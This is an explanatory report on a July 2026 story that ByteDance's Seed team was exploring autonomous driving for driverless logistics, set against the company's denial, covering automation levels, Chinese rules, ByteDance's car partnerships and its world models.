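# ByteDance and autonomous driving: the July 2026 report on driverless logistics and the company's denial

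## ByteDance, its AI units and the terms used for self-driving

On 13 July 2026 the Chinese business news outlet 36Kr reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was exploring autonomous driving. According to its article *字节探索自动驾驶， Seed世界模型团队负责* (2026), the project belonged to a research team at Seed, ByteDance's unit for large AI models, and one intended use was driverless logistics, which means moving goods by road in vehicles with no driver on board. ByteDance answered that it does a lot of early research, including in physical AI (AI for vehicles, robots and other machines), but has no plan for a smart driving business. This answer is consistent with the report if the project is only research, or if "smart driving" means only software that helps a human driver. But 36Kr also tied the logistics work to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance unit that sells to customers, so the two accounts conflict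 if "smart driving" includes every kind of self-driving.

### ByteDance, Seed and Volcano Engine

ByteDance was founded in 2012, is based in Beijing and runs the video apps TikTok and Douyin, according to The Information's profile *ByteDance*. Douyin, which serves China, brings in most of the money. Revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion and net profit was $42 billion, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*. Profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 while the company spent more on AI, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

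ByteDance earns little from AI by comparison. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, cited a South China Morning Post figure of about $4 billion a year. No Chinese company has publicly claimed more, but this is only about 2% of ByteDance's 2025 revenue. A company this size can keep a team researching self-driving for years without selling anything, so a project would not by itself be evidence of a self-driving business.

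Seed, founded in 2023, is ByteDance's research unit for large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and image generators. 36Kr calls it a first-tier strategic department. According to the company description reproduced in *消息称字节正探索进入自动驾驶领域，由 Seed 世界模型团队负责* (Yang, 2026) on the day of the report, Seed looks for new routes to general intelligence and works on language, speech, vision, computing infrastructure and world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change, given past observations and a choice of action. In 2025, The Information reported on Seed's world model project, naming video games and virtual reality as the obvious uses and adding that simulated scenes could help train robots and self-driving cars.

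The team in the July report worked under Zhou Chang, who joined ByteDance from Alibaba in 2024. Zhou started with multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. ByteDance added visual generation to his remit in 2025 and the Seed Robotics team in 2026, so by July he also ran its work on embodied intelligence, the common Chinese term for AI that controls a body, usually a robot. These fields are close to autonomous driving, but ByteDance Seed did not advertise any driving work. Its *Multimodal Interaction & World Model* page covers a vision-language model, a model that generates and edits images, and an agent that operates computer screens. The papers on the page date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about a project that 36Kr described as in early preparation in mid-2026.

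Physical AI, the term in ByteDance's reply, means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. 36Kr called autonomous driving and embodied intelligence the two fields where physical AI will arrive first, then in the next sentence counted autonomous driving as a form of embodied intelligence. The terms are loosely defined, but driving research is physical AI research under either usage. ByteDance's reply is therefore consistent with driving research at Seed but doesn't confirm any.

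Volcano Engine (Volcengine in some English reports) is ByteDance's cloud business. It set up a division for car industry customers in 2020, and its president, Tan Dai, has said that no other cloud provider gave cars a first-tier division sooner. The division works with carmakers on the smart cockpit, which includes the screens, voice assistant and other software for the people in a car, but not the software that drives it. Volcano Engine's sales role grew in July 2026, when ByteDance broke up its workplace app Lark. Stanciuc reported that Lark's product developers went to the group behind the chatbot Doubao, and its sales and support staff went to Volcano Engine.

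ByteDance denied plans for a *business*, so it matters which unit a project belongs to. Work at Seed can lead to a paper, a model for other teams to use, or nothing, so a team there is easy to reconcile with the denial. Work in Volcano Engine's car division needs a customer and a price, and if it puts a vehicle on public roads, it also needs permits and someone responsible for a crash. A logistics line there is much harder to reconcile with the denial, unless it was only an idea at the time.

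### Who is driving at each level

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels. The scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is usually called J3016. China has its own version, GB/T 40429-2021, which is broadly similar, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The table uses the names that Smith gave for the original scale in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*.

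| Level | Name | What the feature does | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Neither steers nor holds speed continuously | The person | An ordinary car |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The person | Cruise control that keeps its distance |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The person, who must keep watching | A Xiaomi SU7 with Xiaomi Pilot on |
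| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | The system, but a person must take over when prompted | A feature for motorway traffic jams |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving in set conditions and needs nobody on board for safety | The system | A robotaxi; a driverless delivery van |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving anywhere | The system | None in service |

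*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE standard, stresses that a level describes a feature and not the vehicle. The same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 once the driver switches the feature off. Each feature has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions its developer built it for.

The driver of a Level 2 car is driving the whole time, even when the software is steering. In March 2025, for example, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province at night, with its driving system on, when the system detected an obstacle and told the driver to take over. According to Xiaomi's data, the driver did so at once. The car still hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h, and all three people inside died (Li Fusheng, 2025, *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart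 Driving Cars*).

In a robotaxi such as Waymo's, by contrast, the passenger doesn't have to drive. The system is at Level 4 because it works only in a certain area and under certain conditions, and within those limits it must reach a safe stop without help from anyone on board. A driverless delivery van is also at Level 4, but has no driver's seat. People still monitor these vehicles remotely. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 for test and demonstration vehicles initially require one remote safety officer per vehicle and, with approval, allow one officer for three vehicles. Operators there must also send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes.

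China is still settling who is legally responsible at each level of automation. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver is responsible for traffic violations as usual. For Levels 3 and up, a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the national legislature published on 28 August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations that happen while the system is driving. A manufacturer that blames something else would have to prove it. The draft had not become law by 21 November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. For compensation after a crash, the Supreme People's Court told courts in September 2026 to apply the Civil Code and the existing traffic law. These let victims claim from the maker of a defective vehicle, or from both the maker and the driver if a defect in a car with assisted driving combines with a mistake by its driver.

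Small delivery vans fall largely outside that draft. Chinese officials class them as "functional driverless vehicles" (*gongnengxing wurenche*, 功能型无人车), a category that also includes street-cleaning machines and mobile vending carts. The draft only directs ministries to write separate rules for this category, and for now cities and districts write their own. In Yantai, a port city in Shandong, rules in force since May 2026 set test requirements and speed limits for low-speed vehicles at Level 4 or above. A company running delivery vans would therefore face quite different rules from one supplying driving software to carmakers, which is one reason to doubt that "smart driving business" naturally covers both.

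### What the Chinese terms cover

*Zidong jiashi* (自动驾驶) means autonomous driving. Chinese standards use the term for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving within its permitted conditions. In public debate, people often reserve it for Levels 4 and 5, where nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

*Fuzhu jiashi* (辅助驾驶) means "assisted driving". For Level 2, regulators use a longer term, *zuhe jiashi fuzhu* (组合驾驶辅助), "combined driver assistance". *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国标发布* (2026), in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, gives the official definition, which is that the system helps with steering and speed provided the driver keeps watching the traffic and controlling the vehicle. About 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have such a system.

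*Wuren wuliu* (无人物流), literally "logistics without people", describes a use of self-driving technology rather than a level of automation. TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, first translated it as "unmanned logistics" and a day later as "driverless logistics". The term can cover both parcel vans and heavy trucks. *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026), a plan from three Shanghai authorities, sets a freight target for heavy trucks with Level 4 autonomous driving, which are to carry the equivalent of more than 800,000 standard containers by 2027.

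ByteDance used the term *zhineng jiashi* (智能驾驶), smart or intelligent driving, which is not on the scale of driving automation levels. Li Fusheng called it more a marketing term than a technical one. Carmakers have used it mostly for Level 2, often with "high-level" in front. Some also advertised "Level 2.9" or "Level 2.999" to suggest that a car was close to Level 3, and Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, found "L2+++" as well.

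But the term is also used officially, and for systems far above Level 2. A 2023 national standard for the digital maps used by self-driving systems has *zhineng jiashi* in its title. A photo caption on the same page where China Electronics News defined combined driver assistance called a Level 4 minibus in Zhejiang a "smart driving" minibus.

36Kr also used the terms loosely. Its July article opened with autonomous driving, but later described ByteDance's move as one into *assisted* driving that would complete the smart features of a whole car. Those are different products with different customers. For English readers, TechNode's *ByteDance denies plans to enter smart driving business* (2026) also blurred the distinction between smart driving and autonomous driving. It kept ByteDance's term in the headline, but began the text with a denial of plans to enter "the autonomous driving sector".

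36Kr used the narrower term, *zidong jiashi*, throughout its passages about the project, and ByteDance's reply would have been clearer if it had done the same. ByteDance's use of *zhineng jiashi* is weak evidence of intent, though, because the term is also common in the Chinese car trade.

### What carmakers may call assisted driving

The same loose use of terms has worried regulators since 2025, because buyers were mistaking Level 2 cars for autonomous ones. The limits that followed apply to companies selling cars, so they do not cover ByteDance's replies to journalists.

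The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued the first of them on 25 February 2025, a month before the Anhui crash. The annex to their notice, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, bars companies from naming or marketing a Level 2 system in words that suggest it can serve as an autonomous driving system. It also requires them to explain to users what the driver remains responsible for and what the system's limits are. The notice has no penalties of its own, as the law firm CMS pointed out in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, so a breach falls under the general rules for vehicle approval and recall. Advertising law is harsher, and Sixth Tone reported a warning from the Ministry of Public Security that misleading advertisements could cost a company five to ten times what it had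 spent on them.

After the crash the industry ministry became more specific. On 16 April 2025 it met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and told them to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Li Fusheng gave a longer list from the minutes, which also ruled out "high-level smart driving", "eyes-free", "hands-free" and "take over", the last because a driver at Level 2 never hands over the driving and so cannot take it back. The ministry recommended "driving-assist" instead. Its public statement was much milder. The word list comes from a picture of the minutes that spread on social media and a transcript that Reuters saw and one attendee confirmed. This is decent evidence of an instruction, but the list is not a published rule. Some companies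 obeyed within days, including Horizon Robotics, a supplier of driving systems, which launched new products on 18 April as "Level 2 driving-assist solutions".

That August, the two agencies proposed putting more of this in writing in a draft notice, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025). It would require carmakers to show safety warnings prominently in the car and its app, and bar them from switching off the function that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Consultation closed on 15 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on the draft records no later step.

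Regulators took up the subject again in 2026. A mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 four agencies began a year of inspections that includes checking whether marketing matches what a car can do. The draft traffic law would forbid advertisements that contradict the conditions in which an autonomous system can operate. The Supreme People's Court's September opinion also provides remedies for buyers when a seller has misled them about a car's level of automation.

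## 2019 to June 2026: ByteDance's car business and its earlier denials

ByteDance had been in the car industry for almost seven years when 36Kr published its report. It began as an investor, then sold software and computing to carmakers, and by June 2026 was helping to design cars for a new brand. No published account from these years describes it supplying the software that drives a car, but its work was close enough to car-making to encourage rumours. The company denied three of them before July 2026.

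### Stakes in Li Auto and QCraft

ByteDance's first car investment was in Li Auto, which makes electric cars that can also run on petrol. Li Auto announced a $530 million funding round on 16 August 2019, including $30 million from ByteDance, according to Dongxing Securities' *汽车行业：理想汽车完成C轮融资* (2019). The round valued Li Auto at about $2.93 billion, so ByteDance bought roughly 1% of the company. Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, invested nearly ten times as much. Fortune (2020) named ByteDance among Li Auto's backers when the carmaker listed on Nasdaq the next summer. ByteDance committed another $30 million in a private share sale alongside the listing, according to Global Venturing's *Li Auto charges onto public markets with $1.1bn IPO*. These sums are small for ByteDance, and a stake this size gives an investor little say in what a carmaker builds.

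QCraft is more relevant because it develops self-driving technology. In March 2021, when QCraft was testing its system on minibuses in parts of China, people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that ByteDance was investing in the company. Accounts differ on how much. Bloomberg's *ByteDance said to invest in Chinese self-driving startup QCraft* gave "at least $25 million" as the size of the whole round. Pandaily's headline, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Invests $25M in Self-Driving Startup QCraft*, presented that amount as ByteDance's own contribution, although QCraft had said only that it raised tens of millions of dollars. Five years later, Liu Xi (2026) of the National Business Daily wrote in *字节否认布局智能驾驶，但智驾岗位仍在招聘，物理AI成大厂新战场* that ByteDance had co-led the round and invested more than $25 million. That is possible if the round was much bigger than Bloomberg's minimum, but the figure may repeat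 the earlier confusion between the size of the round and ByteDance's share.

ByteDance was still known as a QCraft backer in December 2022, when TechNode's *Self-driving car startup QCraft secures strong investment in Series B1* reported another funding round. By then QCraft was working with Horizon Robotics on automated driving for mass-produced cars. The investment is good evidence that ByteDance took an early interest in self-driving, but it did not give the company a driving product of its own.

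### In-car software and the Mercedes-Benz agreements

ByteDance started its own car work in 2020. According to Liu, it formed a connected-car team, drawn mainly from the phone maker Smartisan, to develop an in-car information and entertainment system. That year, Volcano Engine also began offering ByteDance's recommendation algorithms to car companies.

ByteDance's work with Mercedes-Benz in China also began with entertainment. In 2023 the long-wheelbase E-Class got Volcano Cheyu, an app that gave passengers Douyin's short videos and the news service Jinri Toutiao, according to Bangkok Post's *Mercedes-Benz teams up with TikTok owner ByteDance on AI technology*. In August 2024 Volcano Engine and Mercedes-Benz China signed a memorandum on smart cockpits, large language models and big data. They wanted the cockpit to search for information online, respond faster and handle more situations, Yicai's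 *Mercedes-Benz China, ByteDance's Cloud Arm Link Arms on AI, Smart Cockpits* reported. Mercedes-Benz had received permission for Level 4 tests in Beijing a week earlier, but no evidence connects ByteDance with those tests.

Mercedes-Benz and ByteDance added driving assistance to their partnership on 23 September 2025. The upgraded agreement also covered smart cockpits, digital research and development, marketing and customer operations, according to *Mercedes-Benz China deepens strategic cooperation with ByteDance* (Gabriella, 2025). Beijing Zitiao Network Technology signed for ByteDance, whereas Volcano Engine's own company had signed in 2024. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Sept. 24)* (2025) called the driving part "autonomous driving", which is probably a loose translation. Yicai's *Mercedes-Benz Deepens Smart Car Partnership With China's ByteDance* called it smart assisted driving, as did *字节跳动否认进军自动驾驶*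 (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper.

None of these accounts explains what ByteDance would do for assisted driving. Mercedes-Benz already had a supplier, the Chinese driving company Momenta. It first invested in Momenta in 2017, and the two developed the driver assistance in the new S-Class together, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported when they renewed their partnership in February 2026. ByteDance's share may therefore have been computing and development tools, which Volcano Engine was already selling to other car companies. The first product of the wider partnership was a cockpit for the electric CLA that runs ByteDance's Doubao model.

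### What Volcano Engine sells to carmakers

Doubao, the product that drivers notice, is the large language model behind ByteDance's chatbot of the same name. In a car, it interprets what people say and passes their requests to the car's other software. In the Roewe Jia Yue 07, the assistant that Volcano Engine developed with the carmaker SAIC connects to the vehicle controls, navigation and driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *Roewe Jia Yue 07 Debuts Doubao Cockpit Assistant* (2026). Such a connection may let a driver control the driver assistance by voice, but it does not mean that Doubao decides when to brake.

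*From Cockpit to Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Doubao was the most widely used language model in China's new mass-produced cars, appearing in models priced from 100,000 to 300,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $44,000). At the 2026 Beijing motor show, Volcano Engine announced that, by its own count, more than 7 million vehicles had Doubao, across over 50 brands and 145 models. That averages about 48,000 cars per model, which is plausible for popular cars, but the count doesn't show how often people talk to the assistant or how much carmakers pay for it.

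Of everything Volcano Engine sells to the car industry, its marketing and data services have the least to do with driving. They grew out of ByteDance's main business. Douyin picks videos with a recommendation algorithm, which estimates from someone's past behaviour what will interest them next. A carmaker can use the same method to decide which customers should see an advertisement for a new model, or which owners might want a service offer.

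The training platforms have the most to do with it. In July 2025 a Volcano Engine representative told reporters that the company supplied "efficient algorithm training platforms" to many car customers. Training a driving model takes a great many specialised chips for weeks at a time, so a developer may prefer to rent them. In general, the work on such a platform is divided like this:

1. The customer brings recordings from its cars. These include camera video, often radar or laser measurements, the car's speed and position, and what the human driver did with the wheel and pedals. The customer also brings the design of its model, or picks an existing one to adapt.
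2. The platform stores the recordings and helps the customer's engineers sort and label them. Most driving is uneventful, so they search for rarer scenes, such as a cyclist crossing an unlit road.
3. The platform spreads the training over many chips. The model receives a scene and predicts, say, the path the car should take over the next few seconds. The training software measures how far this is from the path the human driver took, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the gap smaller. It repeats this over a huge number of scenes.
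4. The engineers test the model on scenes it has not seen, either recorded or simulated. Where it fails, they look for more examples of the same kind and train it again.

Training produces a file of weights. The customer still has to shrink the model to run on the chip in its car, connect it to the steering and brakes, add safety checks and test it on the road. The finished system is the customer's product, and the customer pays Volcano Engine for the computing even if the system never reaches a car.

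Volcano Engine could therefore work for driving developers and still say it had no driving business. The step from one to the other is not very large, though, because people who run a training platform learn a lot about how driving models are built, and ByteDance has plenty of computing power. As Liu pointed out, it lacked a service on the road, like Baidu's robotaxis, that would keep supplying it with real driving data.

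### AIVA: a ByteDance cockpit with someone else's driving system

Volcano Engine's closest involvement with a car was through AIVA, a brand that Saidou Technology launched in Beijing on 9 June 2026. Saidou had belonged to the carmaker Seres under the name Landian, but in late May it raised about 6.67 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion) and took on new shareholders. Chongqing state investors then held 34.5%, Seres 32.96% and the battery maker CATL 9.89%, according to KrASIA's *Seres-backed AIVA debuts, with first car model set for unveiling this year*. Some reports, including Global Times' *ByteDance denies reports about car-making* (2026), described Saidou as a Seres subsidiary, which was out of date by the launch. Saidou kept close ties to Seres, which was to build the cars and employed Saidou's chairman, Zhang Zhengyuan, as an assistant vice president.

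Seres wanted to depend less on Huawei, which supplies its successful AITO brand with everything from chips and an operating system to driving software. Seres paid Huawei more than 75 billion yuan (about $11 billion) between 2022 and mid-2025, according to Gasgoo's *Seres launches new AIVA brand to reduce Huawei dependency* (2026). For AIVA, several companies split the work that Huawei does for AITO.

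Volcano Engine provides the Doubao model and the cockpit system for every AIVA car. 36Kr reported that Seres gave it the lead in developing how people interact with the car, along with more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in funding. An insider told Sina Tech that a second company, Yitu Technology, also works on the cockpit (*赛豆新车智驾方案确认元戎启行，弋途科技负责智舱*, 2026). Yitu makes middleware, the software that connects a car's applications with the systems underneath. ByteDance's investment arm had led a funding round in Yitu in February 2026, so ByteDance did have a financial interest in one of AIVA's suppliers.

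According to 36Kr, Volcano Engine ordered a customised Nvidia chip called Thor Z and put it in an add-on unit, the "AI Box", so that the cockpit model can run inside the car. Nvidia also sells Thor chips for driving systems, but 36Kr described only a cockpit role for this one.

For assisted driving, AIVA chose DeepRoute.ai, a Shenzhen company that also develops robotaxis and self-driving light trucks. The first English version of 36Kr's July report named Horizon Robotics instead. This looks like a translation error, because 36Kr's Chinese text and Gasgoo's report on the launch both name DeepRoute. The insider who spoke to Sina Tech also confirmed that it was DeepRoute, although neither DeepRoute nor Seres had commented publicly at that point. Internet Info Agency's *AIVA Unveils First BEV Range-Extended Crossover* (2026) named DeepRoute as well, but it is a weaker source because it priced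 the car at 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, while the company's own price range starts above 200,000.

The choice of DeepRoute is some of the best evidence that ByteDance had no assisted driving system ready to sell in mid-2026. AIVA would have been an obvious first customer, because its slogan was that AI comes first and the car second, its backers were trying to get away from Huawei, and ByteDance was already its main technology partner. The arrangement also gave ByteDance a reason to enter the assisted driving business, though it doesn't show that ByteDance had decided to. Someone in the self-driving industry told 36Kr that a car's smart features will hardly work as a whole unless the cockpit and the assisted driving are integrated.

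It is less clear how far ByteDance's role went beyond supplying parts. AIVA's press release, *AIVA Launches a Pioneering, New Model for AI Vehicle Industry* (2026), announced that AIVA and Volcano Engine would "jointly define, design, and develop a new generation of AI vehicles". Press releases tend to exaggerate partnerships, but Gasgoo's *Did AIVA Make the Right Bet on AI* also cited insiders who said Volcano Engine was more deeply involved than in its earlier joint development with Roewe. These descriptions help explain why people took AIVA for a ByteDance car.

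### The denials of July 2025, January 2026 and June 2026

Rumours of a ByteDance car had circulated for almost a year by then. The Paper collected the company's answers to them when it covered the July 2026 report. Those answers are narrower than the headlines suggest.

| Date | Rumour | What the company denied | What it did not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | ByteDance was preparing a "Doubao car" business, working with Volcano Engine's car cloud | The Doubao car, and any smart driving business plan at Volcano Engine | Driving research elsewhere in ByteDance |
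| 7 January 2026 | ByteDance and a carmaker were building cars together | Any plan to build cars | Software or design work for another company's cars |
| 6 June 2026 | Saidou was Doubao's car brand, or a way for ByteDance to build cars | Any plan to build cars or launch a car brand, and any equity partnership with Saidou | Driving software |

Only the July 2025 answer mentioned driving. In it, a Volcano Engine representative said that Volcano Engine supplied training platforms and had no smart driving business plan *itself* (自身). The July 2026 denial also used the term "smart driving", but applied to ByteDance as a whole.

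English reports made the other two denials sound broader than they were. Global Times, citing China Securities Journal, wrote that ByteDance denied in January that it had any plan to enter the automotive sector. This can't be meant literally, because Volcano Engine had had a car division since 2020. The Paper reported only a denial of plans to build cars. On the June denial, Gasgoo wrote that ByteDance's cooperation with the industry was "limited to" technical services such as models and cockpits, but the wording in the Chinese statement was *zhuyao shi* (主要是), "mainly", which leaves room for other work. TechNode's *ByteDance says it has no plans to build cars* (2026) was closer, with "focus on".

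The denials about building cars have held up. AIVA's first model, the ME7, debuted around the beginning of October 2026 and was still Saidou's car with Doubao inside, according to CNFOL's *提供豆包大模型 将覆盖20万元以上主流市场 AIVA ME7全球首秀* (2026). The claim that ByteDance has no stake in Saidou is also probably true. The shareholdings that KrASIA listed add up to about 77% and do not include ByteDance, and nobody has reported a hidden stake in the remainder. However, the January rumour may have had some basis. Five months after ByteDance denied building cars with a carmaker, Volcano Engine promised on stage to help define and design them. ByteDance's answer was accurate about who makes the car, but it would have been wrong to infer from it that no such partnership was coming.

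The July 2025 denial of a smart driving plan is harder to judge. The strongest evidence against it from this period is the Mercedes-Benz agreement, which ByteDance signed two months later and which included assisted driving. But the agreement is compatible with the denial if ByteDance was supplying training tools, and AIVA's choice of DeepRoute also supports the denial. The denial therefore fits what is known up to June 2026. 36Kr's July 2026 report challenges it more directly by placing the driverless logistics work in Volcano Engine's car division, the same business that had denied any driving plan a year earlier. Even if 36Kr was right, the denial may have been true at the time, since Volcano Engine could have changed its plans over the following year.

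## 2024 to 2026: ByteDance's world models and how such models are used for driving

The Seed team that 36Kr named in July 2026 worked on chatbots and AI video before driving. ByteDance wanted a world model by the end of that year, and by 5 December it had shown one on stage but not released it. Its video models can already help other companies make training data. A world model for driving is harder to build because it must correctly predict what happens when a vehicle steers or brakes, and ByteDance has little of the data needed to train one. Seed therefore has a good reason to study driving even if ByteDance never wants to sell a driving system.

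### Zhou Chang's team

Zhou Chang finished a doctorate at Peking University in 2017 and spent the next seven years at Alibaba. There he led work on M6, an early multimodal model, and later became technical lead for Qwen, a family of language models that anyone can download, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026).

He joined ByteDance in September 2024. He later took over the image generator Seedream and the video generator Seedance after one senior colleague went on leave and another quit, Tech Buzz China reports. By 2 June 2026 he was also in charge of the robotics team, and ByteDance was looking for a senior technical lead for embodied intelligence, according to a summary on the technology news site DoNews.

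A driving research project under Zhou could therefore draw on ByteDance's video generator, world model and robots. This makes 36Kr's claim that the project belonged to his team organisationally plausible. Zhou had left by November, according to TMTPost's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* (2026).

### What a world model predicts

Traffic is uncertain, so a world model for driving predicts a probability distribution over future observations, given the past ones and a sequence of planned actions:

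$$p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\; a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, such as one frame from each camera. The action $a_t$ might be a steering angle and an acceleration, and $H$ is the number of steps the model predicts. Different actions lead to different futures from the same starting point. If the van brakes, for example, the truck ahead grows slowly in the picture instead of quickly filling it.

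A video generator learns a distribution over videos given a prompt, which may be a sentence, a picture or another clip. If asked for a van overtaking a truck, it will probably produce a convincing overtake, but it doesn't have to predict correctly what would have happened if the same van had pulled out half a second earlier. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes general video generators, which are meant to produce good pictures across many subjects, from world models, which need precise control over the actions of the vehicle they simulate.

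QbitAI's *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」* (2026) uses a cup as an example. Current generators can keep a cup looking the same throughout a video, but it is harder to track its position while someone picks it up, puts it down or knocks it off the table, and to predict how it falls.

The term is also used more broadly than this definition. In June 2026 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorted world models into renderers, simulators and planners. TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026) explained that video generators are renderers, because their developers optimise them to look believable rather than to be physically accurate. A company can therefore release a "world model" that would be no use for driving.

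*ReSim* shows how a developer can turn a renderer into something closer to a simulator. Yang and colleagues started with CogVideoX, a general model that makes video from text. They first trained it on about 4 million short driving clips without labelled actions, then added about 173,000 clips that included the vehicle's path, roughly half from real driving and half from the CARLA driving simulator. Each clip lasts 4.9 seconds. The model receives the first nine frames and, in most cases, the path the vehicle is about to take, and predicts the next 40 frames.

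They then tested ReSim on recordings from Waymo vehicles, which it had not trained on. They gave it a path and measured how far the vehicle in the generated video strayed from that path. ReSim scored 0.86 (lower is better), compared with 1.89 for Vista, an earlier driving world model, and 0.58 for the real footage. So the training worked, at least for ordinary driving over a few seconds.

### The Genie 3 target

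*ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 36Kr report that world models came first among ByteDance's four AI priorities for 2026. They also had the largest data budget of any kind of model, an eight-figure sum in yuan (roughly $1.5 million to $15 million). That is small for ByteDance, but it covers only data.

ByteDance aimed to release at least one version by the end of the year and to match Genie 3, according to Zimubang's *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026). Genie 3 is a Google model from 2025 that generates a scene at 24 frames per second as the user moves through it. Zimubang says the scene stays consistent for several minutes, but Li Yutong (2026), in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型*, reports that Google put it at about a minute at a 2026 games conference. Google released Genie 4 on 28 October, so matching Genie 3 would no longer put ByteDance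 level with Google.

In September, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was personally overseeing a model that would generate interactive scenes for the company's Pico headsets, possibly from October. According to Constantin's summary, the model would run in the cloud at about 20 frames per second, with a delay of about 0.05 seconds. ByteDance didn't comment. People familiar with the matter told Li Yutong that some of the rumours were wrong, but she didn't say which.

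The public first saw the model in October, at a technology show put on by ByteDance's Douyin group. The presenter used a keyboard and mouse to fly a paper plane around a generated room, created a spoon and climbed along it, then opened a door into outer space. QbitAI noted that ByteDance had not formally released the model. The demonstration is decent evidence that ByteDance has a model that responds to actions, but it shows little about how long the scenes last or how often they go wrong. Climbing a spoon is also a weak test of how well the model simulates physics.

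ByteDance's released models are easier to judge. They include several parts that a world model could use:

| Date | Model | What it produces | Does the scene respond to the user's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Depth Anything 3 | The 3D shape of a scene, from pictures or video | No |
| October 2025 | Seed3D 1.0 | A 3D object from one picture, ready for a robot simulator | Only once the object is in a simulator |
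| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | Video with sound | No |
| April 2026 | Seed3D 2.0 | 3D objects with better shapes and surfaces | Only once the object is in a simulator |
| 31 July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | Video with sound, up to 30 seconds at a time | No |
| 2 December 2026 | Seedance Space | 180-degree 3D video for a headset | Probably not |

The Seed3D models are the most directly useful for physical AI. Developers can load the 3D objects these models generate into simulation software such as Nvidia's Isaac Sim, according to TechNode's *ByteDance unveils Seed3D 1.0 model for high-fidelity 3D generation* (2025). The simulator then computes the physics, so the generative model doesn't have to. *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) describes its model as an audio-video generation model, although the paper's subtitle mentions "world complexity".

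Of ByteDance's releases, Seedance Space looks most like the one Bloomberg described. It is built on Seedance 2.5 and came out with a new headset, the Pico Space Pro. Li Yutong reports in *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* (2026) that ByteDance calls it the world's first *immersive video* generation model. Phoenix Tech's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026) quotes a slogan about walking into the video. But ByteDance also promised 3,000 minutes of finished video on the first day and another 60 every day after. This sounds like a catalogue of videos to watch, and neither account describes a user changing what happens in a scene.

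ByteDance had therefore not met its target by 5 December, though it still had time. Seedance 3.0 may arrive in late December, according to a film-maker's post reported in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026). A stock market brief, CFi's *字节世界模型催化临近* (2026), gives 16 December as the date of ByteDance's next developer conference. ByteDance has not announced what Seedance 3.0 will do.

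### Is Seedance 2.5 a driving simulator?

Some Chinese coverage describes Seedance as a tool for self-driving. Phoenix Tech wrote in December that Seedance's uses had spread from film and advertising to embodied intelligence and autonomous driving, but it named no customer or source.

ByteDance Seed's launch post, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), instead calls Seedance 2.5 a "video creation model" and describes editing tools for "complex fields like film and advertising". Users can supply a text prompt and up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for reference, but the listed inputs don't include steering or braking commands. Seed launched the model in the video app Jimeng and the paid version of Doubao, which suggests that it isn't being sold as a driving simulator.

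The best evidence for a link with driving is a list of companies that ByteDance published on launch day, which included the carmaker XPeng. According to TMTPost, Noematrix (穹彻智能) uses Seedance to make training data for robots, a flying-robot company uses it to make difficult practice scenes for its drones, and the machinery maker XCMG uses it to make training videos for workers. TMTPost didn't say how XPeng uses it. XPeng also builds robots and needs advertisements, so it could be using Seedance for either of those rather than for driving.

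In Seedance 2.5, a user can build a rough scene from plain grey 3D shapes, set how everything moves and where the camera is, and have the model turn it into realistic video. A driving developer could use this to stage a near miss at a junction. Seedance 2.5 can probably help make training data for driving, but as released it can't test a driving system, because it generates the whole clip in one pass and the scene can't change in response to the driving software.

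### Making training data for rare events

Developers can search recordings for rare scenes, but very few recordings show a child running out between parked cars. Developers can't safely stage such scenes with real children, so they generate them.

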